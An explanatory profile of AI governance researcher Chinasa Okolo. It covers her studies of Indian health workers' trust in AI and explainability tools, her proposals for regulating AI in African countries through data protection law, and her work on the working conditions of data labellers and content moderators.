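# Chinasa T. Okolo on AI governance in Africa and the Global South

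## Who is Chinasa Okolo, and what did her research with health workers find?

Chinasa T. Okolo is a Nigerian-American computer scientist who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use AI. She came to the field through interviews with health workers in rural India, most of whom had never heard of AI.

Okolo was born in Kansas City, Missouri, according to her website (some profiles wrongly say Nigeria, her parents' home country). She studied computer science at Pomona College in California from 2014 to 2018. In her final year she tried an eye-tracking program that struggled to find her face unless she sat in direct light. That experience and Joy Buolamwini's research on bias in facial recognition helped turn her towards AI and its effects, she told Pomona College in a 2023 interview. She finished a doctorate in computer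 science at Cornell University in 2023 and joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington policy institute, as a fellow that August. TIME magazine put her on its second TIME100 AI list in September 2024 (the date in her CV). XOL Africa's *Nigerian-American AI researcher Chinasa Okolo named among TIME’s most influential people* (2026) presented the listing as news two years later.

She has since left Brookings. She is the founder and scientific director of Technecultura, where she does research and advocacy on AI governance and on AI safety, the effort to keep AI reliable and prevent serious harm. Her work covers how African governments can govern AI and data, what the geopolitics of AI means for the continent, and how data collection and algorithms can marginalise Africans. She is also a policy specialist at the United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and advises governments,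 multilateral bodies, companies and nonprofits, according to Global Inclusive Growth Summit's *Dr. Chinasa T. Okolo*. She wrote for the journal *Science* on public interest AI in 2025 and on critical minerals in 2026.

Her earlier papers use the term Global South for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. She now prefers Global Majority, which refers to countries in those regions that have suffered economic marginalisation and whose people count as minorities elsewhere. The newer term covers mostly the same countries but also implies a claim about power.

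### Twenty-one health workers and an imaginary app

Community health workers are local people, often with little formal medical training, who give basic care and advice in people's homes. In India they are women known as ASHAs (accredited social health activists), whose pay depends on results. By 2020 companies and charities were building AI tools for them. In *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) asked the workers what they thought of this, and believed they were the first to do so.

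Okolo and her colleagues interviewed 21 women health workers in western Uttar Pradesh between June and August 2020. They held the interviews by telephone because of COVID-19, and a local charity found the participants. The women had 12 years' experience on average. Ten had used a smartphone for a year or less, and four did not have one.

Each woman received a short Hindi video over WhatsApp half an hour before her interview. In it, a health worker visits a mother whose baby has a fever and a cough. She points her phone's camera at the baby, using a fictional app that diagnoses pneumonia. She reads out the result, which includes 65 breaths a minute and chest indrawing (the chest pulling inwards as the baby breathes), and gives antibiotics. People tend to praise a technology when its makers ask about it, so the researchers filmed two versions of the story. Eight women saw a delighted mother,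 and 13 saw a mother who distrusts the app and decides to take her baby to a clinic. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, though groups that small could reveal only a very large difference.

None of the 21 health workers could say what artificial intelligence was, but many reasoned fairly well from the video. Nine worked out that the camera must be detecting signs of illness, and ten supposed that the app did what they did themselves. But they expected too much of the app, including abilities that nothing in the video suggested. Some women thought that if it could recognise pneumonia, it might also recognise hunger, cancer and pregnancy problems, and one expected it to store her records forever.

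The health workers were not worried about losing their jobs to an app. They pointed out that an app cannot weigh a baby or take a child to the health centre, and that somebody has to carry the phone. One woman did expect villagers to stop trusting her if she and the app disagreed, and three said they would not tell patients when that happened. Another did not want the extra typing. They worried less about privacy than the researchers did. They considered phone numbers and identity numbers sensitive, but generally not a baby's health data, and 12 of the 17 smartphone users shared the phone with their families.

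Seventeen of the women said they would trust the app, and six would accept its diagnosis over their own, but 19 thought patients would side with the health worker. Fifteen expected to know when the app was wrong and said they would rerun it until its diagnosis matched theirs, while only one considered that she might miss a mistake.

That plan would not work, because a worker who repeats a test until it matches her own judgment learns nothing from it. Okolo and colleagues thought the women were more likely not to challenge a wrong diagnosis at all, and they called the level of trust concerning, given that the video mentioned errors. They may be right about the danger, but the video is weak evidence for it. The health worker on screen tells the mother that the app "has been tested and shown to be highly effective" and makes few errors, and the app gets nothing wrong in either version. Women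 who then called it trustworthy were partly repeating what the researchers had just told them.

### Showing workers the reasons

If workers cannot tell when an app is wrong, one remedy is explainable AI, a set of methods meant to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tried these methods with 35 health workers in Uttar Pradesh, this time in person.

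Each woman sat in a health centre with an iPad and a life-size doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. The doll stood for a newborn with jaundice, in which a pigment called bilirubin builds up in the blood and yellows the skin. She photographed the doll, and the app gave a severity rating and pictures explaining it. The researchers had drawn the screens beforehand and chose before each interview which result to show, so the app used no AI.

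The pictures were simplified from the output of two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME builds a simple stand-in for the model to find which inputs mattered to a single prediction. Its picture showed the baby with the important body parts in yellow and the rest in grey. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Its busier screen showed the original photograph and three more images of the baby, one for each severity level, dotted with yellow and green squares above a number line. The team had removed the red that both methods normally use because the charity's staff warned that health workers would read it as danger.

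All 35 health workers struggled, and only one could use the colour bar that served as a key. Some thought the row of pictures showed different babies, or one baby falling ill, recovering and relapsing. When the researchers added "95% confidence" as a label, one woman read 95 as a body temperature in Fahrenheit and then could not work out what 3 and 2 meant. Many read -0.000010 on the number line as 10. The Hindi translation was also a problem, because the closest word to "predicted" also means "prophecy". When a picture contradicted a worker's intuition, she tended to doubt her own knowledge of jaundice, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong".

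The most common misreading was subtler. The workers thought the highlighted areas showed where the baby had jaundice, when they were meant to show which parts had led the app to its answer. The workers knew that jaundice affects the whole body, and said so when the picture was not in front of them. But the researchers had used yellow to mark important areas in an app about an illness that turns babies yellow, so a woman who saw a yellow stomach and said "jaundice" was reading the picture sensibly.

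The two readings often agree. Yellowing spreads down the body as jaundice gets worse, so yellow feet are both a sign of severe illness and a good reason for an app to report it. The readings differ when the model relies on something irrelevant. If the app were reacting to a yellow blanket, a good explanation would highlight the blanket, but a worker who took highlights for symptoms would miss the only warning that the app was relying on the wrong thing.

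During the fieldwork the team tried pink, and then no colour, with circles, squares and written labels. Three women came closer to the intended meaning of the colourless LIME picture, and some understood the SHAP version with help. Okolo and colleagues write that removing colour "drastically improved" understanding, but their findings show that only a few women benefited and most still saw symptoms in the pictures. They admit that they cannot tell whether the confusion came from their drawings, the complexity of jaundice, or LIME and SHAP themselves. They also had no comparison group. They cite earlier work in which even data scientists misused such tools, so the difficulty may come more from the tools than from the setting in rural India.

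The women still wanted explanations, both to learn from, since they had only a few weeks of medical training, and to persuade parents to take a diagnosis seriously. Many imagined a list of the symptoms behind the result that they could repeat to a family, which neither method provides.

### One explanation, read closely

Take the baby in the 2021 video and suppose that the app came with a SHAP explanation (the numbers here are invented). SHAP starts from the model's average output and adds a contribution for each input until it reaches the output for this case:

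f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Suppose the model estimates a 0.10 chance of pneumonia for an average child and 0.90 for this child. The screen breaks the 0.80 difference into +0.40 for a breathing rate of 65, +0.30 for chest indrawing and +0.10 for fever.

The health worker can conclude that the breathing rate raised the score more than any other input. This is useful because ASHAs already count breaths by hand, so she can check the rate. If she counts 40, the app's main evidence for pneumonia was a bad reading. She would then need to run the app again rather than subtract 0.40 from the score, because a SHAP contribution is an average over many combinations of inputs, and the model's output with the correct rate might be quite different from 0.50.

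Suppose instead that she also counts 65. She then knows that the camera measured correctly, but not that the baby has pneumonia. Babies breathe fast for other reasons, such as crying, and the explanation covers only how this model weighed what it measured. The 0.90 means "nine in ten" only if somebody has checked that nine in ten children with that score had pneumonia, preferably children like the ones in her village. It doesn't measure how ill the child is. The screen also won't show any sign that the app doesn't measure, however serious it is. If the baby looks to her like it needs a hospital, nothing in the explanation is a reason to wait.

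It would be hard to achieve this with a number line. Telling health workers to count the breaths and look at the chest would provide most of the benefit without explaining the model.

### What the field was missing

Studies like the two with health workers were rare. For *Making AI Explainable in the Global South* (2022), Okolo, Dell and Vashistha searched three scholarly databases with 192 combinations of terms and found 208 papers. They kept 16 after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. Six of the 16 were about India and one was about Africa as a region. Thirteen applied a technical method such as SHAP, all using at least partly local data. Only three, including the 2021 study described above, involved the system's intended users, and only one team had tried to put its system into use.

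They compared the 16 papers with roughly 18,000 on explainable AI from the same three years. This overstates the gap, because they screened the 16 by hand but took the 18,000 straight from Google Scholar. Still, if the same screening cut the 18,000 to a thirteenth, nearly 1,400 would remain, so the gap is real. Their search covered only work in English, which may partly explain the lack of papers from Latin America. A separate review of more than 200 user studies supports their finding. It checked whether researchers had considered cultural differences in what people expect from an explanation, and Global Bar's *AI* (2024) reported a pro-Western bias.

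In *You can't build what you don't understand*, Okolo and Lin (2024) asked 12 people building AI for social causes why developers in these countries do not make more use of explainable AI. Their projects ranged from cassava disease detection in Uganda to the targeting of humanitarian aid. All 12 thought explainable AI would help them in their own work, but only three used it. The others mentioned the effort, computing power and expertise it takes, and some doubted that it would mean much to users who were new to AI. One developer had tried LIME and SHAP on gender bias in the translation of Ugandan languages and found that they missed too much.

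Okolo and Lin emphasize incentives most. They write that many who used explanation methods did so mainly to get papers published, and they see a "severe incentive misalignment" at the expense of users. But only three people in the sample had used these methods, so "many" means three at most, and ten of the 12 participants worked in academia, where publishing is part of the job. A further paper by Okolo and Lin (2024), in *Explainable AI in Practice*, also reports interviews with 12 practitioners and opens with the same summary, so the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence.

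Okolo was the sole author of two papers on these themes. *Optimizing Human-centered AI for Healthcare in the Global South*, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2022, discusses designing health AI around the people it is meant for. *Navigating the Limits of AI Explainability*, from 2023, is about novice users in places with few resources. By the end of that year she had become openly doubtful of explainability, telling Pomona College that it "can be kind of seen as a band-aid solution" for models that nobody can see into. She put more hope in interpretable models, which people can follow without a separate explanation. The jaundice study makes her preference easy to understand, although a simple model with a number line under it would also have puzzled the women in that study.

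### From imagined apps to real ones

Interviews like these can reveal kinds of misunderstanding, but they are a poor way to measure how common each one is. The participants were a few dozen women whom one charity could reach in one Indian state, so they don't represent health workers in general. Okolo speaks no Hindi and relied on colleagues and translation. The larger weakness is that no participant used a working app on a sick child. What a health worker says on the phone about an imaginary app may differ from what she does when a real one contradicts her in front of a worried mother.

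An imaginary app also has no error rate, so the studies by Okolo and her colleagues could not show how much trust is too much. A worker with a few weeks' training might do better to follow an accurate app but to overrule a poor one. The researchers treat deference as a danger throughout, which is a reasonable precaution in medicine.

Research with real systems has begun to fill the gap. Health workers in India now use chatbots that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and *ASHABot* (2024) examines one of them. The workers treated its answers as authoritative, much as the women in 2020 had said they would, while their supervisors worried about extra work and about who would be responsible for mistakes. The researchers recommend presenting such a chatbot as a fallible supplement. The study is better evidence of high trust than the interviews about a video, because the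 workers were using a real tool.

Okolo's advice that developers need to understand a health worker's job before they build for it has also held up. The George Institute's *Large AI model community health workers* (2025) describes building another such chatbot. The software team did not fully understand what an ASHA does, and the field team in India could not follow the programming concepts. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), on AI roleplay as training for these workers, treats the 2021 study as early work from before language models. It also draws on both of Okolo's studies for a concern that still applies, that workers are getting tools whose failures they are not equipped to spot.

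The findings about colour bars and confidence labels have become outdated sooner than the others, because a chatbot can now explain its answers in ordinary Hindi, with no number line to misread. These explanations may not help, though. A chatbot can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer, and workers who mistook a highlighted picture for a fact about the baby may make the same mistake with a fluent explanation.

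### What she took into policy

The 2021 paper already contains much of the policy argument. Okolo and her co-authors noted that many lower- and middle-income countries, including India, had no laws protecting people from the risks of AI, and that no regulator required observational clinical studies of medical AI. Developers were measuring success by accuracy when they should have been measuring whether care improved. Okolo and her co-authors also borrowed a principle from the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, that technology magnifies existing human intent and capacity but cannot substitute for them. For example, a phone that detects pneumonia is of limited use if the ambulance comes too late, as some of the women said it did.

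She began working on the African Union's AI strategy in June 2022, while still a doctoral student, and later helped draft Nigeria's AI strategy and contributed to the International AI Safety Report. What she tells policymakers and the public still reflects her research with health workers. When BusinessDay covered her TIME listing, she said that many AI tools are oversold and "simply don't work", and that simpler algorithms or basic automation could often do the same job. She also said that ordinary users need to know enough about AI to recognise its limits.

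## How does she think African governments should govern AI?

Okolo thinks African governments should begin with the data protection laws most already have. She wants them to update those laws for AI, enforce them, and take their time over separate AI laws. She also wants governments to be more sceptical of companies that offer AI as the answer to problems such as corruption or failing public services.

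### Data protection first

In *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* (2024), Okolo argued that data protection laws offer a practical base for AI law. These laws govern how organisations may collect, use and share personal data. AI systems depend on data, so a country that regulates data already regulates part of AI. When she wrote, about 36 of 54 African countries had data protection laws and none had an AI law. In *Shifting the narrative on AI in Africa* (2024), a Brookings podcast interview, she said amended data laws can protect people "for the meantime", because full AI laws will take a while to write.

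She wants data laws to go beyond privacy and cover the quality of data and the treatment of data workers, the people companies pay to collect, label and check data. She also wants governments to look for gaps in their health, labour and education policies.

Her precedent is the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came before the AI Act and, she argued, laid the foundation for it. Asiegbu and Okolo (2024) were more cautious in *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa*, writing that the GDPR "can arguably be seen" as having helped. That caution is right, because the AI Act takes much of its structure from EU product safety law, which requires manufacturers to check a product before selling it, and a single case can't show that one law led to the other.

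A larger difficulty is that data law does little about harmful decisions made by AI systems. Suppose an app like the one in Okolo's 2021 study came into use and missed one in five cases of pneumonia. Data law could stop the developer from selling the children's records, but it would do little for a parent whose child was misdiagnosed if the app had handled every record properly. Godwin Agaba Ochube makes this complaint about Nigeria's 2023 data law in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), writing that it covers what happens to data but largely leaves out biased or discriminatory decisions by AI systems.

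Okolo now says much the same. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) counted about 38 of the 55 African Union members with data protection laws that cover automated processing, and called these laws insufficient to regulate AI. Their count relies partly on a 2022 source, so it may be low. AlgeriaTech's *The Regulatory Gap Africa Can No Longer Ignore* reports that 44 African countries have data protection laws, but only 25 have safeguards against automated decisions. If that is right, fewer than half of African countries have data rules that directly address decisions made by AI systems.

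Enforcement is the other weak point. In the Brookings interview, Okolo called the 36 laws "quite robust" but saw little enforcement given the scale of bad practice, though she credited Kenya with actively pursuing violators. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić, 2026) reports that Nigeria also fined a major commercial bank hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024 for breaking the country's data protection law. The fine is some of the best evidence for starting with data law, because existing regulators can already penalize violations.

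### What counts as a strategy?

Okolo told Brookings that national AI strategies "cannot take the place of effective AI regulation". These strategies are governments' published plans for developing and overseeing AI, and they usually have no legal force. She also found their effects hard to judge, since many set targets for 2030 or later.

In early 2024 she listed seven countries with these documents: Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal and Tunisia. By July 2025 she and Raji listed 13, adding Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Nigeria and Zambia.

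The two lists use slightly different criteria. The first named seven countries that had "drafted national AI strategies", and a few months later Asiegbu and Okolo described the same seven as having "national AI programs". The 2025 list includes both strategies and draft policies. Rwanda is on all of them, though Okolo had singled it out in the podcast for drafting a policy when other countries were writing strategies. Any total for late 2026 therefore depends on what one counts. South Africa's cabinet adopted a draft policy in 2026, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), which would bring her list to at least 14 if drafts count.

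International rankings have also undercounted African AI strategies. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the indexes that score countries on their readiness for AI. (Diallo and Smith designed the study and wrote the first draft. Okolo and three others analysed the case studies.) In 2021 Stanford University's AI Index listed only Kenya and Tunisia as African countries with announced strategies, although Mauritius had published one in 2018 and Egypt in 2019.

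The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, covered 52 of the African Union's 55 members, far more than competing indexes. But its measure of open data came from a source that covered only 23 African states, and the index gave the others zero. A country that scores 60 on one measure and has no data on a second would average 30, the same as a country that scored 60 and zero.

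The researchers then looked at four countries, which the 2022 index had ranked out of 181:

| Country | World rank | What Diallo and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 57 | Best score in Africa, but weaknesses in its data protection law |
| Egypt | 65 | Incentives for technology firms that the index missed |
| Kenya | 90 | More government effort on AI than its score suggested |
| Angola | 163 | Low score deserved, with more urgent needs such as clean water |

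They recommend better public data, stronger data protection, cooperation between African states, and more public consultation and technical training. They also want future indexes to consider a country's economic and geopolitical circumstances and how fast it adopts technology.

The complaint about missing data is convincing, but the case studies are less so. For Kenya, the evidence of progress is a taskforce, a ten-year plan and a presidential order to draft a law, which show only what the government intends. Diallo and colleagues also fault the Mauritian law for neglecting private firms, yet they write that it applies to "entities based in Mauritius", which would normally include companies. Poverty may explain why a country scores low, but it doesn't make the country any readier for AI.

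### The African Union's four groups of risk

The Continental AI Strategy is the African Union's AI plan for its 55 member states. The African Union's Executive Council endorsed it in July 2024, about seven months before the deadline that Asiegbu and Okolo had expected. Mastercard Foundation's *Global AI Summit on Africa* describes Okolo as a consulting expert who contributed to the strategy. She also contributed to the white paper and roadmap that the African Union's development agency published in 2024. Dozens of experts informed the strategy, so it is not a statement of her own views.

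Okolo and Raji explain that the strategy sorts the risks of AI into four groups:

- **Environmental risks** include electronic waste, carbon emissions and the strain that data centres put on water supplies.
- **System-level risks** come from the AI systems themselves, such as bias, discrimination and failures of data protection.
- **Structural risks** affect the economy and society, for example through unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI.
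- **Risks to African values** include misinformation, threats to democracy and human rights, and the loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity.

The EU's AI Act instead sorts AI systems by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Okolo and Raji see the African Union's scheme as a response to Africa's experience, including pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, which they blame mainly on companies from richer countries.

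Developers have different duties at each European risk level, and systems at the highest level are banned. The African groups instead help a government identify the kinds of harm to look for. If a bank used an AI system to decide who gets a loan, unfair refusals would be a system-level risk and the exclusion of poor women a structural one, but the bank couldn't tell from either label what to test before using the system. A country could use the African groups to decide which harms matter and something like the European levels to decide how strict to be.

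The strategy is also non-binding, though Okolo and Raji say it lays the foundation for a binding regional agreement. The African Union's record on such agreements is discouraging. Okolo told Brookings in 2024 that only 15 member states had ratified the Malabo Convention, the union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data.

### Nigeria's strategy and its unfinished law

In April 2024 the Nigerian government held a workshop to develop a national AI strategy, with experts from Nigeria and its diaspora. Okolo, who helped draft the strategy, recommended that other countries also involve experts from their diasporas. The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), published by Nigeria's national centre for AI and robotics (NCAIR), lists her among 151 contributors. Seven of the others are listed under Huawei and five under Meta, which is relevant because she later warned about companies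 that sell AI to governments.

It is unclear when Nigeria adopted this strategy. Adaramola, in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, dates its publication to 2024. The communications minister announced its launch in April 2025, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* records its adoption on 19 September 2025. In March 2026, Emenike reported in *Tijani* that the strategy was ready to roll out but still needed final approval from the National Assembly. A month later, the government published a review of the strategy's first two years.

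Nigeria's AI bills have moved more slowly. Four of them, by then merged, passed their second reading in the House of Representatives on 3 December 2024. Okolo and Raji focus on one of them, the Control of Usage of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Nigeria Bill. It requires AI systems to respect human rights, privacy and safety, and provides for risk assessment and penalties. But it does not sort systems by level of risk, and Okolo and Raji find that it lacks comprehensive legal requirements and technical specifications. A developer could learn from it that a system must not discriminate, but not how to test for discrimination. They also note that it omits sustainability and inclusive growth, both among the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

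The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill has since become the more likely route to an AI law. It would put Nigeria's information technology agency, NITDA, in charge of regulating AI. Adaramola explains that the bill would require safeguards in proportion to a system's likely impact. NITDA would write the detailed rules, considering factors such as how severe the harm could be and whether it is reversible. The agency could also audit companies, suspend dangerous systems, and impose fines of up to 10 million naira (about $7,300) or 2% of a company's annual revenue in Nigeria.

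This answers part of Okolo and Raji's criticism, because a regulator can update technical rules faster than a parliament can amend a law. But a large company would have little to fear if NITDA chose the fixed fine. For a company with 50 billion naira in Nigerian revenue, a fine of 2% would be 1 billion naira, a hundred times the fixed amount.

The bill has missed several target dates. In January 2026, WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) reported that lawmakers would probably pass it by March. In July, ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported that Shuaib Salisu, the chair of the Senate's technology committee, had said the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks. He also said that it sorted AI systems into "about four or five" categories, so the text may have changed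 since Adaramola found no categories. No news of its passage had followed by November. That month, Aro-Lambo's *Nigeria Needs Legal Framework For AI-driven Dispute Resolution, Says Don* (2026) reported an academic's call for a law on AI and online dispute resolution. The bill would set standards for online dispute resolution, so the call is a small further sign that it is not yet in force.

Nigeria is only partly following the path Okolo proposed. It passed a data protection law before any law on AI. But its AI bill is mainly about digital commerce and government services, and it gives NITDA the lead role and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission a supporting one.

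### Should Africa copy Europe?

The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules to other countries through market power and imitation. The GDPR is the usual example, and Okolo and Raji expect the AI Act to have a similar influence. They cite critics who think European rules don't suit the social norms or economies of poorer countries, and that governments there may be unable to enforce them.

Many Nigerian lawyers seem to agree. Okoro and colleagues found that the lawyers they consulted wanted rules adapted to Nigeria and had limited confidence in its institutions. The sample was small and largely self-selected. Twenty-seven people from a WhatsApp group of about 400 filled in an online questionnaire, and another seven joined a discussion. The researchers also mention Huduma Namba, a biometric identity scheme that Kenya's High Court suspended over privacy violations and the risk of discrimination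 against some tribal groups. They present it as a warning about imported data protection principles, but they also write that Kenya introduced the scheme before it had strong data protection law. The example therefore supports having such a law more than it supports avoiding one.

Okolo borrows more from Europe than her criticism of its influence suggests. She uses the GDPR as her precedent and praises its enforcement, and she and Raji fault the Nigerian bill for lacking risk levels like those in the EU's AI Act. These positions are consistent if a country can adopt a European mechanism and choose its own priorities. Nigeria, for instance, could adopt risk levels and decide for itself to rank an AI system for approving small loans near the top.

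Copying the wording of a foreign AI law is easier than enforcing it. TechTrendsKE's *Nigeria steps into AI regulation* describes AI governance across Africa as increasingly similar in language but not in execution. A homegrown law would face the same problem without staff to enforce it.

### "AI is not Africa's savior"

Okolo also warns governments against techno-solutionism, which means treating a social or development problem as one that technology alone can solve. In *AI is not Africa's savior*, Okolo (2025) described encountering it at the Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in April 2025. At a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, she saw a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". She pointed out that technology companies have a reason to promote such claims, since African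 governments may be their largest customers on the continent.

Claims made by people with an interest in selling something can be true, but that interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence. "The only way" is also a very strong claim. Clinics without electricity need it whether or not they ever use AI.

Okolo concedes that the enthusiasm for AI could do some good. AI requires power, internet connections and education, so investment in it could leave a country with all three improved even if the boom ends. She favours techniques that suit poor connections and cheap devices, such as running models on the device or compressing them so they need less computing power.

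Her judgments about the technology have held up less well. She wrote in August 2025 that AI systems were "quite far from being generally intelligent", which is much harder to defend now. She also considered it infeasible to build a large language model for every African language. Nigeria has since launched N-ATLAS, a government-backed multilingual model, though it covers only a few of the roughly 2,000 languages that Africans speak. Her point about sales pitches does not depend on AI being weak, because a government can still buy a capable system that doesn't suit its needs.

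She also criticises "AI for good" projects, which apply AI to social problems, often through partnerships between technical teams and charities. *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024), which Okolo co-wrote, argues for putting community organisations at the centre of these partnerships. In 2026 she returned to the influence of business in an op-ed for *The Pan-African Review*, "Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment".

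### The cost of waiting

Caution can also do harm. If an AI tool would help health workers catch illnesses they would otherwise miss, more patients go undiagnosed each year that a government spends perfecting its rules. The Atlantic Council's *Engaging generative artificial intelligence in African development* (2025) recommends that AI companies, philanthropies and governments do "whatever it takes" to bring generative AI to every African, in every language and even without internet access. The aim is to prevent an "AI gap" between Africa and the rest of the world.

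The opposing view is that late adopters can learn from other countries' mistakes. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* recommends setting rules before AI spreads quickly, so that Africa does not export raw data and import finished systems. Okolo is closer to this view. She told Brookings in 2024 that slow regulation was "not necessarily a bad thing", and that health care and education should come before AI systems that do not work well.

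But Okolo's case against moving slowly is stronger for regulation than for adoption. A government that takes years to pass an AI law isn't being cautious if people are already using AI, so she proposes amending existing laws in the meantime. Asiegbu and Okolo wrote that countries need not wait for a national strategy to benefit from AI, though Okolo would restrict its use in sensitive areas such as policing, warfare and the law. Countries could still adopt AI quickly where mistakes do little harm, as with a chatbot that helps a shopkeeper write advertisements. Cases like medical diagnosis are harder, because patients can die from a bad tool or from the lack of a good one.

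Other critics think Africa has enough plans and should now carry them out. In *Nigerian cyber security expert highlights Africa's AI shortfall*, Davies quotes Ojo Emmanuel Ademola, a professor of cybersecurity, who told a London conference that the continent "suffers from a shortage of implementation muscle". Ademola wants governments to train people who can audit AI systems and hold powerful companies to account. He also wants a common African position, because 55 separate national strategies "cannot negotiate with the G20".

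Nigeria's government has had some results in promoting AI, but they are not evidence that it can oversee the technology. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026) lists six Nigerian language models, 12 billion naira for research clusters, and support for 45 researchers and startups. It also says that Nigeria went "from zero to 20 AI research papers in 18 months", which cannot be a count of all Nigerian AI research.

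Okolo agrees with much of Ademola's diagnosis and has herself complained about weak enforcement, which also limits what her own proposal can achieve. Extending data protection law to AI would save governments from creating a new regulator, but the existing one would still need staff who can tell whether a bank's lending model is unfair.

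## What does she say Africa and the Global South give to AI, and what do they get back?

Okolo argues that Africa and the rest of the Global South supply AI with labour, data and raw materials, while most of the profit and control stay in richer countries. Her most detailed evidence is about data workers, including the moderators who screen posts for online platforms.

### Who answers for the worker?

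To train a filter that would stop ChatGPT from producing violent or sexual text, OpenAI needed thousands of examples that people had read and labelled. In 2023, TIME magazine reported that Kenyan workers were supplying these labels for less than $2 an hour. Okolo and Tano recount in *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (2024) that each worker labelled 150 to 250 graphic passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, Germany's development agency.

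OpenAI did not employ the Kenyan workers itself. Technology companies often hire outsourcing firms to employ or manage data workers. The technology company decides what the labels mean, how many it needs and what it will pay, and the outsourcing firm turns those terms into daily targets. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) explains that these firms compete for contracts and can lose them by working slowly, so they pass the pressure on to their staff. (Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, rates working conditions on digital platforms.) GIZ describes accuracy targets of 98% or 99%, and Kenyan employers who set contracts to expire just before workers would qualify for benefits.

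Suppose one of the workers starts having panic attacks. She complains to her team leader, who replies that the client sets the quota. She writes to the client, a technology company, which replies that it is not her employer and that its contract requires the outsourcing firm to provide counselling. Both replies may be true. The client could slow the work down but has no clear legal duty to her, while the outsourcing firm has that duty but might lose the contract if it slowed down.

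Okolo wrote *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (2025) with Michelle Du, a former research intern at Brookings. Their central complaint is that companies avoid accountability by exploiting confusion over who is responsible for working conditions. Some workers don't know whom they work for. Kenyans labelling data for the platform Remotasks, for example, were unaware that it belonged to Scale AI, an American company that supplies data to large technology firms. Non-disclosure agreements also make it harder to complain, because workers fear penalties for describing their jobs to outsiders.

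### How good is the evidence?

Du and Okolo cite a survey of over 700 workers, from which Fairwork concluded that none of 15 platforms did better than the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The figures match Fairwork (2023), which surveyed 752 workers in 94 countries and gave no platform more than 5 points out of 10. But Fairwork had published new ratings five months before their article came out. Fairwork (2025) drew on 776 workers and covered 16 platforms, of which three scored 8 and two scored 7.

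The improvement was mostly on platforms for freelancers and translators. Among platforms known for data labelling, Appen scored 3, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1, and Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers 0. Du and Okolo's conclusion therefore still holds for the workers they have in mind. A score of zero means Fairwork found no adequate evidence of fair standards, which doesn't prove that standards are unfair. The scores also depend heavily on written policies. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, went from 1 point to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service, and later surveys would be needed to show whether its workers are better off.

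The evidence on mental health comes from Equidem, a labour rights organisation. Du and Okolo report that 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya described 60 incidents of psychological harm, including depression, panic attacks and post-traumatic stress disorder. Some workers may have reported more than one incident. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) counts 113 workers because it also includes the Philippines. The workers interviewed were not a random sample, so the interviews show that the work can cause serious harm but not how often it does. The companies dispute some of the findings. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said it requires its contractors to provide on-site support at all hours, and OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims.

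Du and Okolo are wrong to write that the World Bank estimates there are "between 150 and 430 million data laborers". The World Bank estimate, from Datta and Chen's *Working without Borders* (2023), covers everyone who does online gig work, including programmers, graphic designers and translators. The low figure of 154 million comes from data on platforms' websites. The high figure of 435 million comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes people who do gig work only on the side. The estimate also leaves out many of the people Du and Okolo describe, such as moderators on an outsourcing firm's payroll, because they are not gig workers.

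### Kenya, Ghana and the risk of losing the jobs

In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya over a mass layoff. The moderators also alleged exploitation and damage to their mental health, but the court decided only that the case could go ahead.

By then, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), Meta had ended its contract with the outsourcing firm Sama after the first Kenyan lawsuits and moved the work to Teleperformance in Ghana, keeping the location secret. Conditions there were reportedly worse than in Kenya. Du and Okolo wrote in October 2025 that Meta also faced lawsuits in Ghana, where moderators at Majorel, a Teleperformance company, alleged cramped housing and constant exposure to content showing murder and abuse.

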